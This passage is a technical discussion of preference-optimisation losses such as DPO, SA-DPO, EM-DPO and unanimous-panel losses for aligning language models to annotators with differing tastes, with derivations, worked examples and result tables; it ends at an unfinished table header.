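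A convex surrogate can still work if the data have a suitable structure. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that strictly convex losses such as the logistic recover Manski's direction under two main conditions. First, the share of people who choose y2 must depend on the features only through the average margin. Second, the average of any other linear combination of the features, given that margin, must be proportional to the margin, as it is for normally distributed features. The error then shrinks as n^(−1/2), and standard confidence intervals are valid.

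Mixed populations usually fail the first of these conditions. In the two-type example, the share depends on the second feature even though the average margin doesn't. The condition holds if everyone's taste vector points in the same direction and only its length varies, but then people differ only in how strongly they hold the same preferences.

### Adding a required gap between scores

Mohri and Zhong look for guarantees that hold for a restricted set of models, H, such as the networks a developer can train. An H-consistency bound has the form

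ranking shortfall ≤ Γ(surrogate shortfall).

Each shortfall compares a model's loss with the best loss in H, and Γ should be zero when the surrogate shortfall is zero. The full version adds a term to each side for the extra loss from using a single model for all pairs.

Typical neural networks can barely separate some near-synonyms, so with the usual losses Γ would have to be at least 1 everywhere. The bound would then be useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1. For example, suppose the scores of two responses can differ by at most 0.01. A model that scores them equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best available loss is 0.688. The surrogate shortfall is only 0.005, but the model can be wrong on every comparison because of how Mohri and Zhong treat ties.

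Their solution is to require every pair of scores to differ by at least γ. They call γ a margin, but it is a requirement on the model, not a difference in anyone's reward. With this gap, a logistic shortfall of s allows a ranking shortfall of at most s/γ. If γ = 1, a logistic shortfall of 0.005 allows a ranking shortfall of at most half a percentage point. But a continuous network can't always keep this gap, because if its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt changes gradually, the difference in their scores must pass through zero.

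Mohri and Zhong therefore build the gap into the loss. Let u be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the other. The margin-shifted loss is Φ(u − γ), which for the logistic loss is −log σ(u − γ). A comparison in the wrong order now costs at least Φ(−γ), so

error rate ≤ average shifted loss / Φ(−γ).

Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the gap proportional to how much two responses differ in meaning, so it requires little separation between responses that mean nearly the same thing.

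This guarantee is weak when people disagree. Suppose a share p > 1/2 of people prefer y2. Because Φ is convex, Φ(h − γ) + Φ(−h − γ) is at least 2Φ(−γ), so the average shifted loss is at least 2(1 − p)Φ(−γ). The bound on the error rate therefore can't fall below 2(1 − p), whatever the gap. In the running example this minimum is 0.898, while a model that ranks the pair against the majority has an error rate of 0.551. For a single pair, the bound can rule out the wrong order only if more than two thirds of people agree.

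Mohri and Zhong assume a ground truth about which response is better. They show that the penalty for requiring a gap disappears as scores grow, but only if the model can rank all the data perfectly, which is impossible when annotators give conflicting labels. They suggest that smaller gaps on controversial pairs might help with mixed populations but don't test this. Requiring a gap also doesn't help recover average reward in the running example. With γ = 1, the shifted logistic loss is minimized at h = +0.38, even further from −1/3 than DPO's +0.205.

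The experiments on SA-DPO measure agreement with one set of labels. They compare SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, which uses a fixed gap and no reference policy. The model trained was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the training data was UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences that a language model produced.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with distinct meanings | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
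| Responses with similar meanings | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

On a second dataset, with a different base model, SA-DPO was about two percentage points more accurate than DPO, and an automatic judge chose its answers 58.5% of the time. These gains in ranking accuracy are useful, but they aren't evidence about populations with conflicting preferences.

A separate test on 100 near-identical pairs is harder to interpret. DPO's training loss stopped at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. The theory doesn't explain this difference, because SA-DPO's required gap is close to zero on such pairs and its loss should therefore be almost the same as DPO's.

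### Optimising the sign estimator in practice

Aouad and colleagues smooth the 0–1 objective by replacing sign(h) with 2σ(λh) − 1. Up to a constant and a factor of two, the result is the Soft Kemeny loss of An and colleagues with a temperature of 1/λ. During training, λ rises from 1 to 15 in steps of 2%.

Increasing λ gradually makes optimisation easier. At λ = 1, the gradient for a pair with h = 1 is about 80% as large as for a pair with h = 0. At λ = 15, it is almost zero, and only nearly tied pairs affect the model. Starting with a large λ could therefore leave many misordered pairs uncorrected. But stopping while λ is small would bring back the bias, because the smoothed loss is then almost a straight line. With standard normal features, minimising a straight-line loss gives the same direction as minimising the logistic loss, and that direction is 13° off in the two-type example.

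The smoothed loss is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum, but the consistency theorem applies to the global one. Kitagawa and colleagues note the same drawback in a smoothed version of maximum score that Horowitz proposed in 1992. The digital twin results show that the approximation can work with thousands of features, but there is no proof that it will find the right ranking.

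The smoothed loss also does poorly in Mohri and Zhong's comparison of surrogates. They consider networks whose scores can differ by at most K, where K is smaller than the required gap γ, and calculate the lowest error bound such a network can achieve, Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ). With K = 1 and γ = 2, this bound is 0.30 for the cubic hinge loss max(0, 1 − u)³, 0.62 for the logistic loss, and 0.83 for the smoothed 0–1 loss with λ = 1. For any bounded loss, it approaches 1 as γ grows.

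That comparison assumes that annotators agree and that the network can't reach the gap. The result can be very different when they disagree and the network can exceed the gap. In the running example, a steep smoothed 0–1 loss brings the bound down to almost 0.449, which is the share of choices that favour y1 and the lowest error rate any ranking can have. No convex loss can bring the bound below 0.898.

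## What can be gained from a little more information about each annotator?

A developer can't distinguish the running example from a uniform population with a margin of +0.205 using anonymous comparisons alone, so they need more information. Some fairly cheap data to collect are a second label from the same person, the time an annotator takes to answer, and a choice among three responses instead of two.

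### Two labels from the same person

Suppose each annotator judges the pair in the running example twice, with independent noise. An annotator chooses y2 both times with probability σ(margin)². Single choices favour y2 55.1% of the time in both populations, but annotators choose y2 twice 44.6% of the time in the three-type population and 30.4% in the uniform one.

Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO. Write m for the average margin and V for the variance of margins across people. A Taylor expansion of σ(margin) around m, averaged over people, gives

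E[σ(margin)] ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The term in σ′(m) drops out because deviations from the average cancel. DPO in effect keeps only σ(m). First-order corrected DPO keeps both terms, replaces m with h, and predicts that an annotator will choose y2 with probability

q(h) = σ(h) + (α/2)σ″(h)V.

Each comparison adds −log q(h) to the loss if the annotator chose y2 and −log(1 − q(h)) otherwise. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO, and the expansion suggests α = 1. Because q can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, Shirali and colleagues put a small positive floor under it before taking the logarithm.

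The expansion is accurate in the running example. With m = −1/3 and V = 6.72, the predicted share is 0.417 + 0.135 = 0.552, and the observed share is 0.551. However, this pair alone doesn't determine h, because the loss reaches its minimum wherever q(h) = 0.551, which happens near −1.21, −0.32 and +1.74. Gradient descent would reach −0.32 from the reference policy, where h = 0, but +1.74 from any h above 0.77.

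In practice, developers also have to estimate V, which anonymous comparisons don't allow. Shirali and colleagues train a second model, J, on pairs of comparisons that share an annotator. It predicts the probability that the same person chooses the second response in both. To estimate the variance for one pair, they give J that pair twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability of choosing y2 both times, and J₂ the probability of choosing y2 once and then y1. Then J₁ + J₂ is the share who choose y2, and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of σ(margin) across people. A second Taylor approximation converts this into a variance of margins:

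V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(m)².

This approximation is much worse in the running example. At the true average margin it gives V = 0.142/0.0591 = 2.40, about a third of the correct value. The estimate is too low because σ is nearly flat at a margin of −4, so it barely reflects how extreme the third type is. During training, h replaces m in this formula too, and the corrected equation then has solutions near −1.77, +0.54 and +1.24. The solution nearest DPO's fit of +0.205 is +0.54, which still has the wrong sign and is further from −1/3 than DPO's fit.

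The same problem affects every isolated pair when α = 1. Substituting the variance estimate into q(h) gives

q(h) = σ(h) − αc sinh(h),

where c is the variance of σ(margin). Near h = 0, the slope of q is 1/4 − αc. A variable between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so when α = 1 the slope can't be negative, and training from the reference policy moves h in the majority's direction. In the running example, the slope becomes negative when α exceeds 1.76. With α = 2, the only solution is h = −0.73, which has the right sign but is too large. This may help to explain why Shirali and colleagues found that values of α above 1 worked better in their simulations. These calculations apply to one pair fitted alone. When many pairs share the same scores, the correction can change a ranking even at α = 1.

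First-order corrected DPO improves an approximation, but it is not consistent. Two labels per person are enough to estimate the average and variance of σ(margin), but many populations share both. For example, if half of a population has a margin of 2.56 and the other half has −1.56, then 55.1% of labels favor y2 and 44.6% of people choose it twice, as in the running example. The average margin in this population is +0.50, but no method could distinguish the population from the running example using two labels per person on this pair.

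The data requirement is modest, since the two labels can be for different prompts. But J must estimate how a person would answer the same question twice, even if nobody in the dataset did so. Asking the same question twice avoids this extrapolation, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the question of whether disagreement in binary data reflects lasting differences between people or ties that a forced choice hides. Repeated labels from the same person can also help answer this question. Labels split 50–50 both in a population of indifferent people and in one divided evenly between two firm camps. But a person asked twice would choose y2 both times about 25% of the time in the indifferent population and almost 50% of the time in the divided one.

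### How long people take to choose

People often decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they find two options about equally good. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate average reward from anonymous choices, with only one choice per person.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology and neuroscience. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two responses, y1 and y2. The total starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, drifting at an average speed v, the person's utility for y2 minus their utility for y1. The person chooses y2 if the total reaches b first and y1 if it reaches −b first. A person with a higher boundary b waits for more evidence before choosing.

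Under this model, a person chooses y2 with probability σ(2bv), so the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 2bv. The average decision time is b tanh(bv)/v, which falls as v moves away from zero. If b = 1, the drifts in the running example are 0.75, 0.75 and −2, and the average times are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.48 in the model's units. If the third type's margin were −40 instead of −4, its choices would hardly change, but its average decision time would fall from 0.48 to 0.05.

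Echenique and colleagues use this information by giving each choice a weight that depends on how long it took. Let z be +1 if the annotator chose y2 and −1 if the annotator chose y1, and let t be the decision time. They find a function w such that the expected value of z × w(t) equals the drift v, whatever v is. The average of z × w(t) over many people then converges to the average drift, however much people differ.

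Such a function exists because, for a person with a given drift, the choice and the decision time are independent. The average of z is tanh(bv), so the average of w(t) must be v/tanh(bv). The density of decision times at drift v equals the density at zero drift multiplied by cosh(bv)e^(−v²t/2). The requirement therefore becomes a Laplace transform equation with exactly one smooth solution. For b = 1, multiplying that solution by 2b gives the following contributions to the estimated average margin.

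| Decision time | Contribution of a choice of y2 | Contribution of a choice of y1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +8.0 | −8.0 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +0.008 | −0.008 |

Here a very fast choice can outweigh hundreds of slow ones, whereas the logistic loss limits how much one firm choice can count. In the running example, the estimate converges to −1/3. Each comparison's contribution has a standard deviation of roughly 4.6, so a developer who knew the boundary would need about 500 comparisons to get the sign right 95% of the time.

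If the boundary is unknown, the developer has to estimate it from the same data. Echenique and colleagues use the average of e^(−λt), which for large λ depends mainly on the fastest decisions. Over very short times, random fluctuations matter much more than drift, so the frequency of very fast decisions shows how far away the boundary is. If L(λ) is this average, their estimate is

[log L(λ) − log L(4λ)] / √(2λ).

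Taking the difference between two values of λ cancels the largest source of bias and leaves a bias proportional to 1/λ. But λ can grow only slowly with the number of comparisons n, or the average would depend on too few fast decisions. Echenique and colleagues choose λ = (log n)^(3/2), so increasing n a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, raises λ only from 28 to 51 and does not quite halve the bias. They prove that the combined estimate of the average drift is consistent, but don't give a convergence rate. When the boundary is known, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

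For linear rewards, Echenique and colleagues regress z × w(t) on the differences in features between responses, which gives a consistent estimate of the average taste vector. A direct alignment loss could use the same idea by adding (h − 2b × z × w(t))² for each comparison. On a single pair, this loss is minimized when h equals the average margin. Echenique and colleagues leave using response times in a full alignment objective to future work.

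This result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for anonymous comparisons, because that theorem covers datasets without response times. A dataset of any fixed size may still completely miss a very small group with extremely strong preferences. The consistency proofs therefore assume that drifts have a known bound, or at least that extreme drifts are as rare as in a normal distribution.

A more serious assumption is that everyone has the same boundary. Suppose half the annotators stop at half as much evidence as the rest. The fastest decisions determine the boundary estimate, so it converges to the lower boundary. The weights are then far too small for the more careful annotators, and their weak preferences count for only about 11% of their true strength. This resembles the earlier problem of unequal noise, since a higher boundary also makes a person's choices more consistent without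 changing the utility difference.

Response times are also hard to interpret because they include reading time. An annotator may need a minute to read two long responses and only a few seconds to choose between them, so the total time partly reflects the length of the text. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for this and for unequal boundaries, but no evidence from language-model annotation supports either adjustment. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

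In simulations that follow the drift-diffusion model, the error of the response-time estimator keeps falling as data grow, while the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levels off. The simulations included uniform, beta, normal and Laplace distributions of tastes. Results were only moderately worse when the boundary was estimated rather than known.

They also used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of 98 taste vectors, each fitted to one person's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, and the Bradley–Terry fit had 0.993 to 0.994. The corresponding angles are about 3.6° and 6.5°. The improvement is encouraging because real decision times only roughly follow the model. But the task involved two numerical features and very little reading,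 and the Bradley–Terry fit was already close to the target.

### Choosing among three responses

Choices among three responses can give information about the spread of people's tastes that choices between two can't. Suppose responses differ in one feature, and half the population has a taste of a for it while the other half has −a. The population then splits 50–50 on every pair, whatever the value of a. But suppose people choose among three responses with feature values of −1, 0 and 1, and choose each with probability proportional to e^reward, which extends the Bradley–Terry model. Then 24% choose the middle response when a = 1, and 5% choose it when a = 3.

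Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply a general version of this result to language models. Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved it in economics in 2012. It says that the full distribution of tastes is identified, meaning that only one distribution fits the choice probabilities, even if each person makes a single choice. The theorem has several conditions:

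- Rewards are linear in known features.
- Each choice involves at least three responses.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- People's tastes are independent of the responses they see.
- Extremely strong tastes are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it.

Variation in the features is essential. Adding one fixed response y3 to the running example would give only two more shares, and it would add an unknown reward for each type. Developers also have to collect new three-way choices, because three pairwise comparisons from different people are not equivalent to one person's choice among three responses.

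Chidambaram and colleagues use the example of opposed tastes, a and −a, to show that pairs are insufficient. The example proves that pairs don't identify the distribution of tastes, but it doesn't show that they fail to identify the average, which is zero for every a.

Under the theorem's conditions, pairs do identify the average taste. If two responses differ by a very small amount X in their features, everyone's margin is small, so the share choosing the second response is again close to 1/2 plus a quarter of the average margin, which here is X · average taste. In a one-feature version of the running example, with tastes of 1.5, 1.5 and −4, a difference of 1 gives 55.1% for y2, as before. A difference of 0.1 gives 49.2%, which is correctly below 50% because the average taste is negative.

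This works because, with linear rewards, every type's margin shrinks in proportion to the feature difference. The earlier impossibility theorem doesn't assume linear rewards. The approach also takes a lot of data, since a developer would need about 11,000 comparisons at a difference of 0.1 to get the sign of the average taste right 95% of the time. Real responses may not differ by such small, controlled amounts. Three-way choices are therefore more clearly useful for targets that depend on separate user types than for average reward.

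Chidambaram and colleagues also consider many pairwise comparisons from each person. These can identify a person's taste vector, but only if there are at least as many different comparisons as features. The digital-twin experiment of Aouad and colleagues has 2,880 features, so this would take at least 2,880 comparisons per person.

### Training a policy for each hidden type

Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which trains several policies and infers which one suits each annotator. The developer chooses the number of annotator types, K, and starts with K copies of the reference policy and an estimate that all types are equally common. Training then alternates between two steps.

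In the expectation step, the method estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. This probability is proportional to the type's estimated share multiplied by the probability that the type's policy assigns to all of the annotator's recorded choices. In the maximisation step, the method updates each type's share by averaging these probabilities across annotators. It then trains each type's policy with a DPO loss that weights each annotator by the probability that they belong to that type. The loss can also handle choices among three or more responses.

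Suppose the method has found the two margins in the running example, +1.5 for two thirds of people and −4 for the rest. An annotator who chooses y1 once belongs to the second group with probability 0.73, and one who chooses y2 belongs to it with probability 0.01. More labels from the same annotator would make these estimates more precise.

Even when the types are identifiable, expectation–maximisation may not find them, because it can stop at a poor solution depending on where it starts. Chidambaram and colleagues start from a simple clustering of annotators and choose K with a validation set. They acknowledge that real tastes probably vary continuously. Their identification theorem also assumes linear rewards, but they train neural networks as policies.

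If the method recovers the types, a developer can obtain the average-reward policy from the trained policies. Each type's policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(reward/β), so raising each policy to the power of its type's share, multiplying the results and rescaling gives the policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(average reward/β). In the running example, this policy produces y2 with probability 0.417. Picking one of the trained policies at random according to the types' shares would produce y2 with probability 0.551, the same as DPO at β = 1.

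Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies differently to protect the worst-off type. They define a type's regret as the reward it loses under the shared policy compared with its own optimal policy, and minimise the largest regret plus the usual KL penalty. In the running example with β = 1, the types' own policies produce y2 with probabilities of 0.818, 0.818 and 0.018. A shared policy that produces y2 with probability 0.24 minimises the largest regret, and every type then has a regret of 0.87.

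This target ignores how common each type is. If the third type made up only 1% of the population, the min-max policy would still give y2 a probability of 0.24, while the average-reward policy would give it 0.81. A designer may have good reasons to protect a small group this strongly, but more data would not bring the min-max policy closer to the average-reward policy.

Computing the regrets exactly requires repeated generation from the shared policy and access to all K trained policies. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore use an approximation that needs less computation. It repeatedly trains with DPO on the pooled data, giving more weight to annotators whose likely type has a high regret. They also describe a version that only chooses how often to use each trained policy. This version is a small two-player game with a proven rate of convergence.

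Their experiments use a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and simulated annotators. In one test, each annotator had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and made a single choice between phrases. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy in each set for each personality.

| Personality | DPO | EM-DPO, two options | EM-DPO, three options | Training with known types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
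| First | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Opposite of the first | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but it remained far below what training with known types achieved. Accuracy fell slightly for the third personality. Selecting the best policy for each group favours methods that train several policies, since a user's group may be unknown in deployment.

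A second test simulated 1,500 people from four countries, who each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The two methods' average accuracies were almost the same, at 73.5% and 73.0%.

The min-max step reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under DPO to 1.73 in the opinion data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality data. These results support the method as a way to reduce the largest regret, but the regrets are calculated from the rewards that the trained policies imply, so they depend on how well EM-DPO identified the annotator types.

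## Which losses are consistent when every type labels every pair?

The methods in the previous section don't require knowing any annotator's type. Shirali and colleagues also study a richer dataset, in which one person of each type labels every pair of responses. The labels on one pair form a panel, which is unanimous if every type prefers the same response. Suppose there are n equally common types, the Bradley–Terry model holds within each type, and the annotators choose independently. A loss that uses only the unanimous panels can be consistent for the average-reward policy.

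### What unanimous panels reveal

Write m₁, …, mₙ for the types' margins and m for their average. A panel is unanimous for y2 with probability σ(m₁) × … × σ(mₙ), and unanimous for y1 with probability σ(−m₁) × … × σ(−mₙ). For any t, σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t. Dividing the first product by the second therefore gives

e^(m₁ + … + mₙ) = e^(nm).

These are the odds of y2 among unanimous panels, so y2 wins a share σ(nm) of them. The share depends on the types' margins only through their average, which equals the log-odds of the share divided by n.

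This is enough to separate the running example from the uniform population that produces the same pooled choices.

| | Three types | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | +1.5, +1.5, −4 | +0.205 for every type |
| Pooled choices favouring y2 | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Panels unanimous for y2 | 1.2% | 16.7% |
| Panels unanimous for y1 | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| Share of unanimous panels favouring y2 | 26.9% | 64.9% |
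| Log-odds of that share, divided by 3 | −1/3 | +0.205 |

Only 4.5% of panels in the running example are unanimous, but the preference they show has the right sign and size. Unanimous panels reflect the full strength of an objection because the chance of unanimity is the product of the types' choice probabilities. If the third type's probability of choosing y2 fell from 2% to 0.2%, panels unanimous for y2 would be about ten times rarer, while the pooled choices would barely change.

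The panel must contain one person of each type. If developers drew three people at random from the population, each would independently choose y2 with probability 0.551. The panel would be unanimous for y2 with probability 0.551³ and for y1 with probability 0.449³. The log-odds of these two outcomes, divided by 3, would be +0.205, which is DPO's answer on the pooled data. Developers therefore need to know annotators' types when they assemble the panels, although the loss itself doesn't depend on who gave which label.

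The identity depends less on equal group sizes than on independent labels. If one type makes up two thirds of the population and another makes up one third, a panel with two people from the first and one from the second gives the same identity, with n now counting seats. But a type that makes up 10% of the population would require ten seats, and larger panels are unanimous less often. If panel members discuss the pair, or all make the same mistake because one response is badly formatted, their labels are not independent and the probabilities no longer multiply.

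### A version of DPO for unanimous panels

Shirali and colleagues turn the identity into a loss by replacing the average margin with h, the margin in induced reward. A panel contributes

- −log σ(nh) if it is unanimous for y2,
- −log σ(−nh) if it is unanimous for y1,
- 0 if its members disagree.

Let η be the true share of unanimous panels that favour y2. On unanimous panels, the loss is DPO's with nh in place of h, so it is smallest when nh equals the log-odds of η. h then equals the average margin, which is −1/3 in the running example. At β = 1, the policy gives y2 the correct probability, 0.417.

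The last line of Shirali and colleagues' proof omits the factor n, though the loss they state includes it. Without n, the fit in the running example would be −1 instead of −1/3, and y2's probability would fall to 0.269. Developers can get the correct loss from ordinary DPO code by deleting the split panels and multiplying β by n, since h already contains the factor β. With three types, running that code at β = 3 produces the average-reward policy for β = 1. The same loss can train a reward model if the difference in predicted rewards replaces h.

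With more than two responses, one set of scores can still fit every pair under this loss, which avoids the misfit that makes DPO depend on how developers sample responses. This is because the shares σ(nm) exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model in which each response's reward is n times its average reward. The earlier example, with two types and three responses whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, shows this difference from DPO.

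| | Pooled choices | Unanimous panels | Log-odds in unanimous panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| y2 over y1 | 50.2% | 73.1% | 1 |
| y1 over y3 | 57.5% | 73.1% | 1 |
| y2 over y3 | 52.0% | 88.1% | 2 |

In the last column, the first two log-odds add up to the third, as a Bradley–Terry model requires. With enough data, the loss ranks y2 first, y1 second and y3 third. This ranking doesn't depend on how often developers sample each response, as long as the sampled pairs link all three.

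For the same reason, developers can collect new labels when a panel disagrees. In their language-model experiment, Shirali and colleagues drew new simulated labels from all three types until the types agreed, and kept the agreed label. The kept label favours y2 with probability σ(nm), as before. Resampling makes every pair count equally, whereas with one panel per pair, pairs that more often produce unanimity count more. This difference doesn't affect the minimiser if the model can represent the average-reward policy, but otherwise the two procedures may lead to different policies.

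### Deriving the whole family

The logistic loss is one of many losses that work on unanimous panels. Shirali and colleagues argue that a consistent loss can depend on π(y1) and π(y2) only through h, because changing the rewards of other responses changes the total probability of y1 and y2 without changing the average margin between them. Let θ be the value of h, ℓ₁(θ) the loss on a panel unanimous for y2, and ℓ₀(θ) the loss on a panel unanimous for y1.

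Let A be the probability that a panel is unanimous. If split panels contribute nothing, the expected loss on the pair is

A[ηℓ₁(θ) + (1 − η)ℓ₀(θ)].

The loss is consistent only if the minimum is at θ = m for every possible average margin m. The slope must be zero there, and η = σ(nm), so for every θ

σ(nθ)ℓ₁′(θ) + [1 − σ(nθ)]ℓ₀′(θ) = 0.

Since (1 − σ(nθ))/σ(nθ) = e^(−nθ), this is the same as

ℓ₁′(θ) = −e^(−nθ) ℓ₀′(θ).

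Shirali and colleagues state this condition more generally, with a sum over all 2ⁿ ways a panel can vote. They prove that with more than three types, the terms for split panels must be zero, which leaves only the two terms here.

Now write q for σ(nθ) and define w(θ) = ℓ₀′(θ)/q. The condition becomes

ℓ₀′(θ) = w(θ)q and ℓ₁′(θ) = −w(θ)(1 − q).

So far this is only a necessary condition, because a zero slope could also be a maximum. To see when it is sufficient, put the two derivatives back into the expected loss. Its slope is

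A[−ηw(1 − q) + (1 − η)wq] = A × w(θ) × (q − η).

Any positive function w gives a consistent loss. The slope is negative when θ is below m and positive when θ is above it, so the expected loss has a single minimum, at the average margin. The function can't be negative at any θ, because that θ would then be a local maximum for a population whose average margin is θ. It can be zero at isolated points, but not over a whole interval, because the loss would be flat there and couldn't be used to distinguish the average margins inside it.

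The average margins on all pairs come from one average reward function, so a single policy can minimise the loss on every pair at once. Within this family, every choice of w recovers the same policy given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The choice of w changes how strongly the loss penalises errors at each value of h, which matters when data are limited or the model is too simple.

A developer can also choose one of the two losses and derive the other. Suppose the loss on a panel unanimous for y1 is ℓ₀ = θ. Then ℓ₀′ = 1, so ℓ₁′ must be −e^(−nθ), and integrating gives ℓ₁ = e^(−nθ)/n. In the running example, the slope of the expected loss is proportional to 0.731 − 0.269e^(−3θ), which is zero at θ = −1/3.

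This loss treats y1 and y2 differently, which is awkward because the numbering of the responses is arbitrary. Swapping the responses leaves the loss unchanged, apart from constants, if w(θ) = w(−θ). Randomising their order also makes an asymmetric loss symmetric on average.

### The same family in probability forecasting

Statisticians studied this family long before anyone applied it to language models. They asked how to score a forecaster who announces a probability q for an event whose true probability is η. A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster announces q = η. Squared error, for example, is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² otherwise. Its expected value has slope 2(q − η) in q, so it is smallest at q = η.

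Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, collect the main results. For differentiable losses, they credit Shuford and colleagues with the theorem that a loss is proper exactly when

−ℓ₁′(q)/(1 − q) = ℓ₀′(q)/q = W(q)

for some nonnegative weight function W. Here ℓ₁ is the loss if the event happens, ℓ₀ is the loss if it doesn't, and the derivatives are taken with respect to the forecast q. The slope of the expected loss is (q − η)W(q), which matches the slope derived above apart from the factor A and the change of variable.

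A language model produces the score h, not a forecast. Converting a score into a probability before applying a proper loss gives what Reid and Williamson call a composite loss, and the function that relates probabilities to scores is its link. For unanimous panels the conversion is q = σ(nh). Since the slope of q in h is nq(1 − q), the two weight functions are related by

w = W(q) × nq(1 − q).

The consistent losses on unanimous panels are therefore the strictly proper composite losses with this link. "Strictly" means that the true probability is the only forecast that minimizes the expected loss.

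Reid and Williamson also explain the weights W(c) in terms of decisions that depend only on whether the probability of an event exceeds a threshold c. A simple loss for such a decision is 1 − c if the forecast is below c and the event happens, c if the forecast is above c and the event doesn't happen, and 0 otherwise. Every proper loss that is zero for a perfect forecast is a weighted sum of these simple losses over all thresholds, where W(c) is the weight on the loss for threshold c.

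In this setting, η exceeds c exactly when the average margin exceeds log(c/(1 − c))/n. The 0–1 loss puts all its weight on c = 1/2, so it identifies only the sign of the average margin. Counting errors on unanimous panels is therefore ordinally consistent for average reward and, unlike the sign estimator, doesn't require symmetric tastes. A loss must put some weight on every range of thresholds to recover the size of the margin as well.

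Leonard Savage's characterisation, which Reid and Williamson restate, shows how to build these losses from any concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The curve's height at η is the lowest possible expected loss when the true probability is η. The expected loss of announcing a forecast q is the height at η of the tangent to the curve at q. A tangent to a concave curve never passes below it, so no forecast has a lower expected loss than η.

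The gap between the tangent and the curve is the excess loss from a wrong forecast. It is a Bregman divergence, a generalised measure of distance. In the running example, DPO's fit of +0.205 predicts that 64.9% of unanimous panels favour y2, but the true share is 26.9%. The excess is 0.14 under the squared error and 0.30 under the logistic loss. Under both losses, the excess is zero only when the forecast equals the true share.

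Bregman divergences have also led to a family of losses for the case where everyone shares one reward function. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) treats preference training as estimating a likelihood ratio for the target policy. All the losses in this family, including DPO, recover that policy, but in the paper's experiments some of them produced models with both a higher win rate and more varied output than DPO did.

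### Four members of the family

In the following table, q = σ(nh) and s = σ(h). The loss on a panel unanimous for y1 is the same with h replaced by −h. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change its minimiser, so the last two columns, which are for three types, give each weight relative to its value at h = 0.

| Loss | On a panel unanimous for y2 | Weight w | Relative weight at h = ±1 | Relative weight at h = ±2 |
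|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log q | n | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−nh/2) | n / (2√(q(1 − q))) | 2.4 | 10 |
| Squared error on q | (1 − q)² | 2nq(1 − q) | 0.18 | 0.010 |
| Shirali and colleagues' second loss | −s − I(s) | s(1 − s) / (q(1 − q)) | 4.4 | 43 |

Each weight is the derivative of the loss in the second column divided by −(1 − q). For the exponential loss, the derivative is −(n/2)e^(−nh/2), and e^(−nh/2) equals √((1 − q)/q), which gives the weight in the table. This loss is also used in boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

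Shirali and colleagues give the loss in the last row to show that the consistent loss isn't unique. I(s) is the integral of (1/t − 1)ⁿ from t = 1 to t = s. They check consistency by solving a quadratic equation, but the weight function gives a shorter route. The derivative of I is ((1 − s)/s)ⁿ = e^(−nh), so the slope of the loss in h is

−s(1 − s)(1 + e^(−nh)) = −s(1 − s)/q.

Dividing by −(1 − q) gives the weight in the table, which is positive everywhere, so the loss is consistent. With three types, the integral can be worked out, and up to a constant the loss is

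3 log(1 + e^(−h)) − 2e^(−h) + ½e^(−2h).

For a badly misordered pair, with h = −4, this is about 1,400, compared with about 400 for the exponential loss, 12 for the logistic loss, and just under 1 for the squared error. With a single type, the second loss has w = 1 and becomes ordinary DPO.

These losses also differ in shape. The squared error on q never exceeds 1, so it can't be convex in h, while the logistic and exponential losses are. In terms of the weight function, both ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are convex exactly when

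−n(1 − q) ≤ w′(h)/w(h) ≤ nq.

This follows from differentiating wq and −w(1 − q) again, and Reid and Williamson give a general version for any link. When h is large, q is close to 1 and the lower limit is close to zero. A convex loss therefore can't give much less weight to extreme values of h than to moderate ones. The squared error gives extreme values much less weight, and it satisfies the condition only when q lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

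### Familiar losses that fall outside

A loss can use unanimous panels and still recover the wrong policy. The table shows where several familiar losses reach their minimum in the running example. The correct value is −0.333.

| Loss on a panel unanimous for y2 | Fitted h | Probability of y2 at β = 1 |
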